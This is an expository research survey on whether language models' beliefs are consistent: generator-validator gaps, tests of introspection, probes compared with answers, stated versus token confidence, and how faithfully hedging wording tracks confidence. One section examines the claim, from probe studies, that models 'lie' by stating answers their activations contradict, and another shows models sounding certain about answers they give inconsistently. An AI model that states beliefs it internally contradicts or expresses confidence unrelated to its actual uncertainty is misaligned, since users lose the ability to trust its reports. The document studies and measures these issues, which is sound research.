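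The argument does not apply to a model trained only to predict text. If its training text is contradictory enough, such a model may predict it accurately while giving both p and not-p a probability above 0.5. A chat model has learned from such text and then gone through post-training, so when it violates the norm, it is hard to tell whether it is irrational or has faithfully learned the contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling the two apart will probably require training models on synthetic text with a known degree of incoherence.

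*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the norm well beyond negation by requiring that all of a model's credences come from a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be. For example, the credence that Canberra is the capital and has a university must not exceed the credence that it is the capital. The test is whether at least one distribution fits all the model's reported confidences, and it doesn't assume that the model contains such a distribution. Good calibration is no substitute for this test. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025), which covers several ways of eliciting confidence, found no strong correlation between how often models behaved incoherently and how well calibrated they were.

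The norm applies to a model's present state, however the model got there. Hofweber and colleagues apply this point to model editing. If a researcher alters the weights until the model assents to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the model has been given no evidence, so it has not rationally revised its belief. The norm still applies to the edited model, which ought to stop believing that Canberra is the capital, although present editing methods fall far short of what an ideal reasoner would do.

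## Producing an answer and judging it

A model can break the coherence norm with a single claim by producing an answer and then rejecting it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False?". Researchers call the prompt for an answer the generator prompt and the prompt for a verdict the validator prompt. Disagreement between the two results is the generator-validator gap. The difference between sampling agreement and the Minimal Assent Connection is one example of this gap.

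### Why the two can disagree

A language model uses the same weights to process "what is 7+8?" and "7+8=15, True or False?", but it computes a separate next-token distribution for each. After the first prompt, the alternatives to "15" are all the other possible continuations, while after the second, the main options are "True" and "False". No term in the pre-training loss compares the probability of "15" after the first prompt with the probability of "True" after the second. If the training text contains many sums but few statements about whether a sum is correct, the model may learn to add well and still judge additions badly.

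A gap could remain even if the network fitted its training text perfectly, because people write answers and verdicts for different purposes. Most people would complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog", but would also agree that a poodle is a mammal. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The model preferred "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" ranked only 554th among the test examples by its probability as a completion. These results don't contradict each other, because "mammal" can be an improbable completion even though poodles are mammals. The difference in purpose does not explain the paper's other example as easily. The model's most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

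### Testing a model on its own answers

Li and colleagues used two designs to test whether a model's judgments agree with its own answers. In one, they asked at random for a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, and the model then had to accept answers it had given as correct and reject those it had given as wrong. In the other, the validator prompt offered two options in random order, and the consistent choice was the one the model had produced as its answer. Both designs prevent a model from getting a perfect score by always replying "correct", which it could do if it were only asked whether its own answers were correct. Guessing gives 50% in both designs.

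They tested six tasks. The arithmetic questions used numbers of up to five digits, and the equation task asked the model to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that it reached a new total. The other tasks were trivia questions, rewriting a sentence in a given style, replying harmlessly to a harmful question, and writing as a persona whose views conflict with the assignment. These are the percentages of consistent pairs:

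| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Equation | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Persona | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 74.6 |
| Harmful question | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 59.9 |

The OpenAI models gave the same stock reply to every harmful question, so Li and colleagues left those scores out. All four models are now several generations old, and the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates also depend on skill as well as consistency. If a model rewrites a sentence to be funnier and then picks the original as funnier, it may have failed to improve the sentence or failed to recognise the improvement.

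To raise these rates, Li and colleagues used a method they call consistency fine-tuning. They collected Alpaca-30B's answers and verdicts, discarded every pair that disagreed, and trained the model to make the remaining text more probable. They then repeated the process with the new model's output. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. With written reasoning allowed on the two mathematical tasks, average consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round and 94.1% after three. Training on all pairs left it at 63.4%, so the gain came from selecting the pairs that agreed.

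Accuracy rose too, on average by 14% for the generator and 6.5% for the validator. Li and colleagues suggest that answers the model both produces and accepts are more often correct, so the filter selects better training text. But on the equation task, consistency rose from 82.4% after the first round to 97.0% after the third while the generator's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.5%, so the model was agreeing with itself about more wrong answers.

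### Comparing all the candidates

Li and colleagues' test only covers answers that the model produces. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a consistent model should also score the other candidates alike, which matters when a model has to grade answers written by someone else. They express both scores as log-odds:

generator log-odds of answer A = log [P(A | question) / (1 − P(A | question))]

validator log-odds of answer A = log [P(yes | "Is A correct?") / P(no | "Is A correct?")]

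The generator score uses only the first token of the answer, and the validator score adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes" and "no". The measure of consistency is the Pearson correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidate answers. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line.

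Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Turkey?" with these invented probabilities, and that "yes" and "no" take up all the probability after the validator prompt:

| Candidate | P(answer) | P(yes) | Generator log-odds | Validator log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Istanbul | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Izmir | 0.06 | 0.30 | −2.75 | −0.85 |
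| Bursa | 0.02 | 0.40 | −3.89 | −0.41 |

Under greedy decoding the model answers "Ankara" and then confirms it, so it passes a test of its top answer. But the validator ranks the three wrong answers in the opposite order from the generator. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.64 over all four answers, which looks fairly good only because both scores are much higher for Ankara than for the rest. Over the three wrong answers alone, it is −0.97. For this reason, Rodriguez and colleagues also compute the correlation separately for correct and incorrect candidates.

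Their training method, RankAlign, takes two candidates at a time. Call the one with the higher generator probability w and the other one l. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log P(yes | "Is w correct?") − log P(yes | "Is l correct?")]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to a difference. For Istanbul and Bursa with β = 1, σ comes to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If the two validator probabilities were the other way round, σ would be 0.8 and the loss 0.22. Training therefore pushes the validator towards the generator's order. Pairs whose generator probabilities are too close together don't enter the training set. The loss makes no use of the correct answer, so if the generator preferred Istanbul to Ankara, training would teach the validator to prefer it as well.

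Rodriguez and colleagues say the gap closed by 31.8% on average. This figure is the gain in correlation, in points on a scale where 100 is perfect, not the percentage reduction in the distance to 100. The next table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B. Mean reciprocal rank measures how high the generator ranks the correct answer, and would be 100 if that answer always came first. The last two tasks have only correct candidates, so their correlations are calculated on those alone.

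| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Mean reciprocal rank before | Mean reciprocal rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories ("a bee is an insect") | 76.4 | 94.2 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Synonyms in context | 58.4 | 76.6 | 17.9 | below 1 |
| Last word of a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 52.9 |
| Trivia | 19.4 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

The loss applies only to the validator's replies, but the generator shares the validator's weights and got much worse on three of the four tasks. On trivia, the model became more consistent but far less able to produce the right answer. The two Llama models of 3 billion parameters lost little generator accuracy on trivia and last words, so the decline may be specific to Gemma. Training the generator to follow the validator instead gave smaller gains in correlation. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated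 than the validator's, because models learn to generate text in pre-training, while judging answers depends more on later training.

Requiring a high correlation is also stricter than requiring coherence. Suppose a model always completes the poodle sentence with "dog" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for both "dog" and "mammal". Its credences are coherent, but its two scores for "mammal" differ widely. The measure works best when only one answer can be right, or when some answers are better than others by degrees, as with synonyms.

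### Questions about language

With facts, it is unclear whether the generator or the validator is closer to what a model believes. Knowledge of language provides a firmer reference point, because the probabilities a model gives to strings directly reflect what it has learned about how the language works. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares these probabilities with metalinguistic judgments, which are the model's answers to questions about the same strings.

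They used four methods. The direct method gives the model "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" and reads the probability of "wings". The simple question first asks which word is most likely to come next, then gives the same beginning, so "wings" would still follow "large". The instruction does the same, but as a command to a helpful writing assistant. The complex question gives the beginning first, then asks for the best next word and ends with "Answer:", so "wings" no longer comes directly after "large". A model that handled the questions perfectly would give "wings" the same probability under all four methods.

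Hu and Levy applied these methods to six models, three Flan-T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict last words, choose between plausible and implausible endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), and recognise grammatical sentences, one at a time and in pairs. The methods gave different results, and measuring probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking the model questions. The models did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged one alone. The correlation between direct and prompted scores was high for some combinations, but it weakened as the task moved away from predicting the next word and as the prompts became less direct.

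Hu and Levy liken this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. On this view, the string probabilities correspond to competence, and a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule. Hu and Levy tried only three kinds of question and gave no worked examples in the prompt, so better prompts might have brought the model's answers closer to its string probabilities.

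One objection to reading much into such gaps is that answering the question is an extra task. The model has to interpret the question, work out its prediction for the embedded sentence and then produce that prediction at a different point in the text. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare this with tests of young children, who may fail because they don't understand the experimenter's question. If Hu and Frank are right, the gap should be larger in less capable models.

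Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them post-trained. Direct measurement had a smaller advantage over questions in larger models, both for predicting last words and for recognising grammatical sentences. The trend for grammatical sentences was only just significant (p = 0.046), and it was nearly flat in two model families, Pythia and OLMo, which scored close to chance when asked. Hu and Frank also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Its direct predictions of last words levelled off early, while its answers to the question kept improving. So when a small model's answers contradict its probabilities, the most likely explanation may be that it is bad at answering questions.

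Producing an answer can add demands too. On puzzles about patterns of digits, models scored higher when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of listed answers than when the models had to write an answer, and this difference was also smaller for larger models. A gap between generator and validator can therefore come from the demands of producing an answer or from those of judging one.

### Whether a model can report its own probabilities

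A large model may interpret the question correctly and still have no access to its own probabilities. Its answer could come from general knowledge of grammar that any similar model would have, so a test of self-knowledge has to show that the answer tracks that model's probabilities in particular.

*Looking Inward* (2024) seemed to show that models have some special access to their own behaviour. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. The models did this better than other models trained on the same facts about those replies. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it could predict its own behaviour best even without special access to it.

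Their remedy is to compare each model with a near-copy that has the same design and training text but different random starting weights. Introspection would require a model's answers to have a clearly higher correlation with its own probabilities than with the near-copy's. Suppose model A's answers have a correlation of 0.20 with A's own probabilities, 0.20 with those of its near-copy, and 0.12 with those of an unrelated model. Similarity between models then explains the result, which would look like self-knowledge if A were compared only with the unrelated model.

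Song and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of the OLMo models differed only in their random starting weights. The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, of which one was grammatical and the other not. For each pair, the direct score was

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The researchers computed the prompted score, ΔMeta, using eight prompts, such as a question about which of two sentences is better English, with "1" and "2" as the permitted answers. ΔMeta was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders for prompts that showed both sentences. To avoid the problems with first-token scores, the researchers added "My answer is" before reading the probabilities.

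All models scored above chance with both methods. Models below 70 billion parameters did better on direct scores, while larger models did better on prompted scores, so a failure to understand the questions can't explain the whole result. But the two methods often disagreed on the same pair, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

To test introspection, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. They correlated each model's prompted scores with its own direct scores and with those of every other model. No correlation exceeded 0.25. A model's prompted scores matched its own direct scores no better than they matched those of a near-copy, its version before or after post-training, or another model in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by 0.03. After the researchers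 controlled for how similar two models' direct scores were, a model's prompted scores matched its own direct scores slightly less well than that similarity predicted.

The second experiment used a simpler task, choosing which of two words better continues a text. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Items of the last two kinds have no correct answer, so shared knowledge of the right answer could not produce agreement between models. The result was the same for all four kinds of text.

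This is good evidence against strong self-access in these models, though correlations this low make a small effect hard to detect. Song and colleagues accept that larger closed models might behave differently. They also didn't train the models for the task, whereas the models in *Looking Inward* were trained to predict their own behavior. The experiments concern preferences between strings, so they don't directly test numerical reports such as "I am 80% sure".

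The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). In one task, they estimated the probability that a model would choose each side of an ethical dilemma after written reasoning, then asked the model to predict that choice without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

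However, Naphade and colleagues did not compare models with near-copies, so Song and colleagues' objection applies to the first result. Naphade and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the second. Asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, a model could come closer to its reasoned choice by analyzing the dilemma more carefully, without any self-knowledge.

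The input text alone can also be enough to predict the answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's stored knowledge (Paris is the capital of France) outweighed a false statement in its context (it is Rome), and found that models could learn from examples to predict this balance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, then trained a simple classifier to predict the same thing from the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier had no access to the model's later processing, yet it predicted the strength of the stored belief more accurately than the models themselves did (50% against 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% against 48% for Gemma 3 27B). Success at this task is therefore no evidence that a model reads the strength of its own beliefs.

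The same problem arises with a model's sampling temperature. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly infers its own temperature, and call this a minimal case of introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts an objection by Song and colleagues that a model asked to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so its report may be based on the kind of text it was asked to write.

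Singh and colleagues' second condition for introspection is that the model must represent its states as its own. By this standard, the result in *Looking Inward* is inconclusive even if the access is real, because the model may just run its usual computation and report the outcome. This distinction matters less for consistency than for theories of self-knowledge. A model that could rerun its computation and correctly state the resulting probability would be consistent, whether or not this counts as introspection.

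### Answers and activations

Researchers can also look for a model's judgment in its activations, the vectors inside the network, rather than in its answers. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on these vectors to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that "yes" is incorrect. Earlier studies had found that probes are on average slightly more accurate than the models' answers, and some researchers concluded that models lie.

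Liu and colleagues tested this reading on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that were already old at the time. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false statements written by volunteers and paid workers online (CREAK). For each question they compared the probability that the model gave the correct answer with the probability that the probe gave it, and divided both scales at one third and two thirds. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

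- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. With 0.1 from the model and 0.5 from the probe, the probe has no better answer to offer, only more suitable doubt.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, for example at 0.1 and 0.9. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they make no claim about intent.
- In heterogeneity, each method does better on different questions. The model may be unsure where the probe is right, and right where the probe is unsure.

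Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident mistakes. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, since they gave moderate probabilities where the models were confidently wrong.

| Accuracy (%) | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, answers | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
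| GPT-J, answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

On CREAK, the models' answers were barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format for each experiment and think a better one would probably change the pattern on CREAK, so some of the apparent deception may come from a badly worded question. They also averaged the model's and the probe's probabilities, using weights they chose on separate questions. For GPT-J on SciQ, this raised accuracy to 90.5%, higher than either method alone. Adding the model's answers should not have helped if the probe simply revealed what the model knew and its answers concealed.

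The probe also has an unfair advantage because it learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its replies beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. A probe may therefore combine information in the activations that the model has not learned to use in its replies. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap early in a model's training. A probe identified with 98.3% accuracy which of nine sentences they had disturbed inside the network, while the model's own answers stayed at chance.

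To lie, a model would have to use the information that a probe finds, represent its answer as false and give it anyway in order to mislead someone. An accurate probe that contradicts the answer doesn't establish even the first of these, because a classifier can find a pattern that plays no part in producing the reply. Liu and colleagues therefore treat confident disagreement as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another. Their results don't rule out deception in newer models, whose internal states may be related to their text in more complicated ways.

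## Stated confidence compared with token confidence

Users can ask a chatbot how confident it is in an answer. Since at least 2022, researchers have compared this stated confidence with scores computed from the model's token probabilities. Some wanted to know which of the two better predicts whether the answer is correct. Others wanted to know whether the two are consistent with each other. Papers often don't separate these two questions.

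A model's stated confidence and token confidence can disagree even when both are perfectly calibrated, or when both rank the answers perfectly. Suppose token confidence is 0.30 for every correct answer and 0.20 for every wrong one, while stated confidence is 0.95 for correct answers and 0.90 for wrong ones. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, yet they differ by at least 0.65 on every answer. Equal ECE or AUROC values therefore don't prove that the scores agree. A difference in either metric does prove that they disagree, because scores that agreed on every answer would have the same ECE and AUROC.

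### Why earlier comparisons seem to conflict

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether the answer was true and read the probability of "True". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) asked for a numerical probability in the reply and found that these numbers were better calibrated than the model's conditional probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) reached what looks like the opposite result, with agreement among sampled answers doing better than stated confidence. Ni et al. (2024) found token confidence better for less common questions.

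Kim and Kang (2026) reviewed these and other comparisons in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Their review suggests that the results differ because the studies compared stated confidence with different things. Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of a verdict on the answer, not of the answer itself. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated each answer's probability from ten samples. Ni and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but their prompt also told the model to say whether it was certain.

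The review covers fifteen methods from twelve studies. Nine took the probability from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six took it from one that did. For four of the fifteen, the paper didn't specify which, so Kim and Kang inferred it from the method. They chose the studies by a targeted search, so these counts show that practice varies but not how common each practice is.

One of the twelve studies, *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024), compared token probabilities with stated certainty on the same questions and found the closest match in GPT-4. This doesn't contradict any of the results on prediction, because the two measures can match closely whether they are good or bad predictors.

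### The same answer in different contexts

Kim and Kang tested whether the choice of prompt alone could reverse a comparison. They used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, four subjects of MMLU, and TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Pairing each model with each of these four sources gave 20 settings, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

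Every model received Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a short guess and the probability that it is correct, and replied under greedy decoding. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the label that marked the answer as correct or wrong. They then computed the answer's token confidence, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, after three different texts:

- the bare question followed by "Answer:", with the answer as the start of the model's reply
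- the question alone, with a reply that starts with "Answer:"
- the original prompt, with a reply that starts with "Guess:", which is where the model had produced the answer.

These are the averages over the 20 settings:

| Score | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
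| Token confidence, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

With the new context, mean token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732, although the answers were the same. The AUROC of token confidence rose in all 20 settings, and its average went from well below that of stated confidence to somewhat above it. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the new context must have changed the ranking.

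The average ECE hardly changed despite large changes in opposite directions. Token confidence was lower than accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and higher in all 20 after the original prompt. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and all answers are treated as one group, a mean token confidence of 0.15 after the bare question is 0.45 too low, and a mean of 0.73 after the original prompt is only 0.13 too high. If the model gets 30% right, the errors are 0.15 and 0.43, so the bare question gives better calibration.

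Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of token confidence from the ECE of stated confidence in each setting. After the bare question, the average size of this gap was 0.304, and switching to the original prompt changed the gap by 0.287 on average. For AUROC, the gap was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. Under each measure, the type of confidence that scored better changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% interval excluded zero in both contexts.

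Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Moving "Answer:" from the prompt to the reply had little effect. When Kim and Kang then added the instruction, which doesn't mention confidence, the AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.549 to 0.722. Two prompts that don't ask for confidence can therefore lead to different conclusions. In one series of edits, adding the request for a probability changed the AUROC by only −0.002, although it raised the mean score.

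Kim and Kang don't attribute the shift to any one part of the prompt, but the style of the reply probably explains much of it. A chat model is likely to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability that its reply begins with "Canberra" depends largely on how often it gives one-word replies. Asking for a short answer removes much of that variation. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since even the simplest prompt asked for a single letter and the AUROC shift averaged only 0.043.

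A second cause is that greedy decoding selects tokens that are probable in their own context. Kim and Kang also collected answers under the short-guess instruction and compared them with the original answers. Both sets had nearly the same token confidence after the bare question, but the original answers scored 0.187 higher after the original prompt. A model's own answer thus has high token confidence partly because greedy decoding selected it.

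The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B, but smaller in models without post-training. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering. Within those limits, the result means that an answer's token confidence is P(answer | text), which is defined only for a specific text.

### What this means for agreement

Kim and Kang mainly compare how well the scores predict correct answers, but their averages are also relevant to consistency. The models stated a mean confidence of 0.913 for their correct answers and 0.813 for their wrong ones. Token confidence under the original prompt averaged 0.833 and 0.658, which is 0.08 lower on correct answers and about 0.16 lower on wrong ones. After the bare question, token confidence was roughly 0.7 lower than stated confidence. A researcher would therefore find these models very inconsistent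 using the bare question but moderately overconfident using the original prompt, even though the models had written the same words. The averages don't show how far apart the scores are on individual answers.

Kim and Kang say that no context is neutral and that the choice of context should depend on how the score will be used. To check whether a stated claim matches its probability, the prompt that produced the claim seems the natural choice, because the model wrote both the answer and the stated confidence in response to it. A threshold chosen in one context should not be used in another. When Kim and Kang fitted a calibration curve to token confidence in one context and applied it in the other, the errors grew in all 20 settings.

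When stated confidence is compared with token confidence, both numbers and the correctness label must refer to the same answer. A researcher breaks this rule by scoring the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" with a stated confidence of 0.8, and the researcher compares this with the token probability of "Canberra". The two numbers concern different claims, so the difference between them doesn't measure consistency.

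Breaking the rule by scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own can even make token confidence look like a better predictor. Under the original prompt, its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference is correct by definition, so its probability tends to be high when the model's answer matches it and low when the model has written something else. The score therefore depends on the answer key, which isn't available when the model is in use.

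Kim and Kang base a checklist for reports on their results. The next table lists the main measurement choices and how much each changed the ECE gap. The original prompt usually gives a different figure from the bare question.

| What to report | Alternative tested | Shift, bare question | Shift, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text before the scored answer | bare question or original prompt | 0.287 | 0.287 |
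| Which answer the score describes | reference in place of the model's answer | 0.054 | 0.224 |
| How the token probabilities are combined | first token in place of geometric mean | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| The rule for marking answers correct | exact match in place of a looser match | 0.181 | 0.005 |
| The method of estimating ECE | three methods without fixed groups | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 |

The checklist also includes the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer, a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, and intervals for the gap. Researchers should call one score better only if it performs better in both contexts. Few of the earlier comparisons could meet this standard without new measurements.

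Stated confidence also has problems. It can vary with the wording of a correct answer, and it distinguishes poorly between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang inserted an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, models gave the dataset's preferred form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative on its list of accepted forms. Across all the datasets, they gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than another model's plausible wrong answer. In 46% of those pairs, both answers received the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. The models did give low confidence to answers taken from unrelated questions, at 0.183 on average.

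Stated confidence, the better of the two scores, may still be too weak for many uses. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated score with a similar AUROC of 0.71. Their simulated model was wrong on 25% of questions. Reducing this to 5% by declining the least certain questions meant losing 52% of its correct answers.

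### Faithfulness: confidence expressed in words

People rarely ask a chatbot to give its confidence as a number, and it usually expresses doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a score for how well such wording matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

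They first split a response into assertions and give each one a decisiveness between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion judging only by the wording of the response. The model's confidence in the assertion comes from sampling agreement. They sample 20 more answers to the same question and calculate

conf(A) = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict A) / 20.

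A vaguer answer doesn't count against the assertion. "August 1961" and "1961" are compatible as dates of birth, while "1962" contradicts both. The faithfulness of a response is then

faithfulness = 1 − average over assertions of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose the response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with a decisiveness of 1.0, and 8 of the 20 sampled answers name another city. The confidence is then 0.6, so the faithfulness is 1 − |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.6. If the response had been "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure", with a decisiveness of 0.6, its faithfulness would be 1. Hedging can also lower the score. If none of the sampled answers contradicted the hedged response, the confidence would be 1.0 and the faithfulness would fall to 0.6.

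The faithfulness of a longer response is 1 minus the average difference between decisiveness and confidence across its assertions. If the model states the capital with decisiveness 1.0 and confidence 0.9, then adds a founding date with decisiveness 0.7 and confidence 0.3, the differences are 0.1 and 0.4. The faithfulness is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which doesn't show that the date is much less faithful than the capital.

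Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to extract the assertions, rate their decisiveness and find contradictions. Its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. The decisiveness ratings are less certain, because *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.21 between ratings from the 2024 method and human ratings of hedging phrases. A revised prompt and a newer judge model raised that correlation to 0.67.

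### The conditional score and its baseline

A weakness of average faithfulness is that a model can score well without ever expressing doubt. If a model always sounds certain, its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. On easy questions with an average confidence of 0.95, it would score 0.95.

Yona and colleagues use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the responses into ten groups by confidence, compute the average faithfulness of each group, and average the ten results with equal weight. The score is what the model would get if its confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence and the average of an even spread is 0.5. Researchers therefore read 0.5 as a sign that the wording bears no relation to the model's confidence.

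But wording that bears no relation to confidence can also score well above 0.5. If a model gives every assertion the same decisiveness d, then

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2.

This is 0.5 for d = 1, 0.66 for d = 0.8 and 0.75 for d = 0.5. A model that hedged every answer at d = 0.5 would therefore score 0.75, although its hedges would not indicate which answers it was unsure of. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness. That is right if the level is always either 0 or 1, but levels drawn evenly from the whole range would score about 0.67.

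Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, even when their sampled answers conflicted, and cMFG lay between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the score a little. The highest was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and GPT-4 reached 0.63 when given examples. Even then, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, so the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and sounded certain about answers that varied.

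The models in that study are now old. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) put the typical score of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, though they present no data for this range. They take it to mean that wording and confidence are only weakly aligned. This reading is fairly generous to the models, because under the formula above, a model with a constant decisiveness of 0.8, whatever its confidence, would score in the same range.

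They nevertheless think faithful wording is easier to achieve than eliminating errors. A model only has to detect its own confidence to hedge faithfully, and its weights already determine that confidence. Avoiding errors requires information about which answers are true, which may not exist anywhere in the network. But a quantity can depend on the weights without being available to the model while it writes. The researchers need 20 more answers to estimate the model's confidence, while the model has to choose its wording during a single answer. Song and colleagues found no privileged access to string probabilities, which is also a reason for caution, although they didn't test hedging or confidence in facts.

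### Prompting a model to hedge

*MetaFaith* measured cMFG for 16 models on ten datasets. The models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple instructions for each dataset. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference overall.

Scores below 0.5 are hard to interpret. A model that is always equally decisive can't score that low if every level of confidence occurs, so a lower score means either that some levels were missing or that the model was more decisive when it was less confident. The confidence estimates may also be flawed. *MetaFaith* reports obtaining the comparison responses by beam search, which looks for the most probable texts. The share of those texts that support an assertion may differ from the share of random samples that do.

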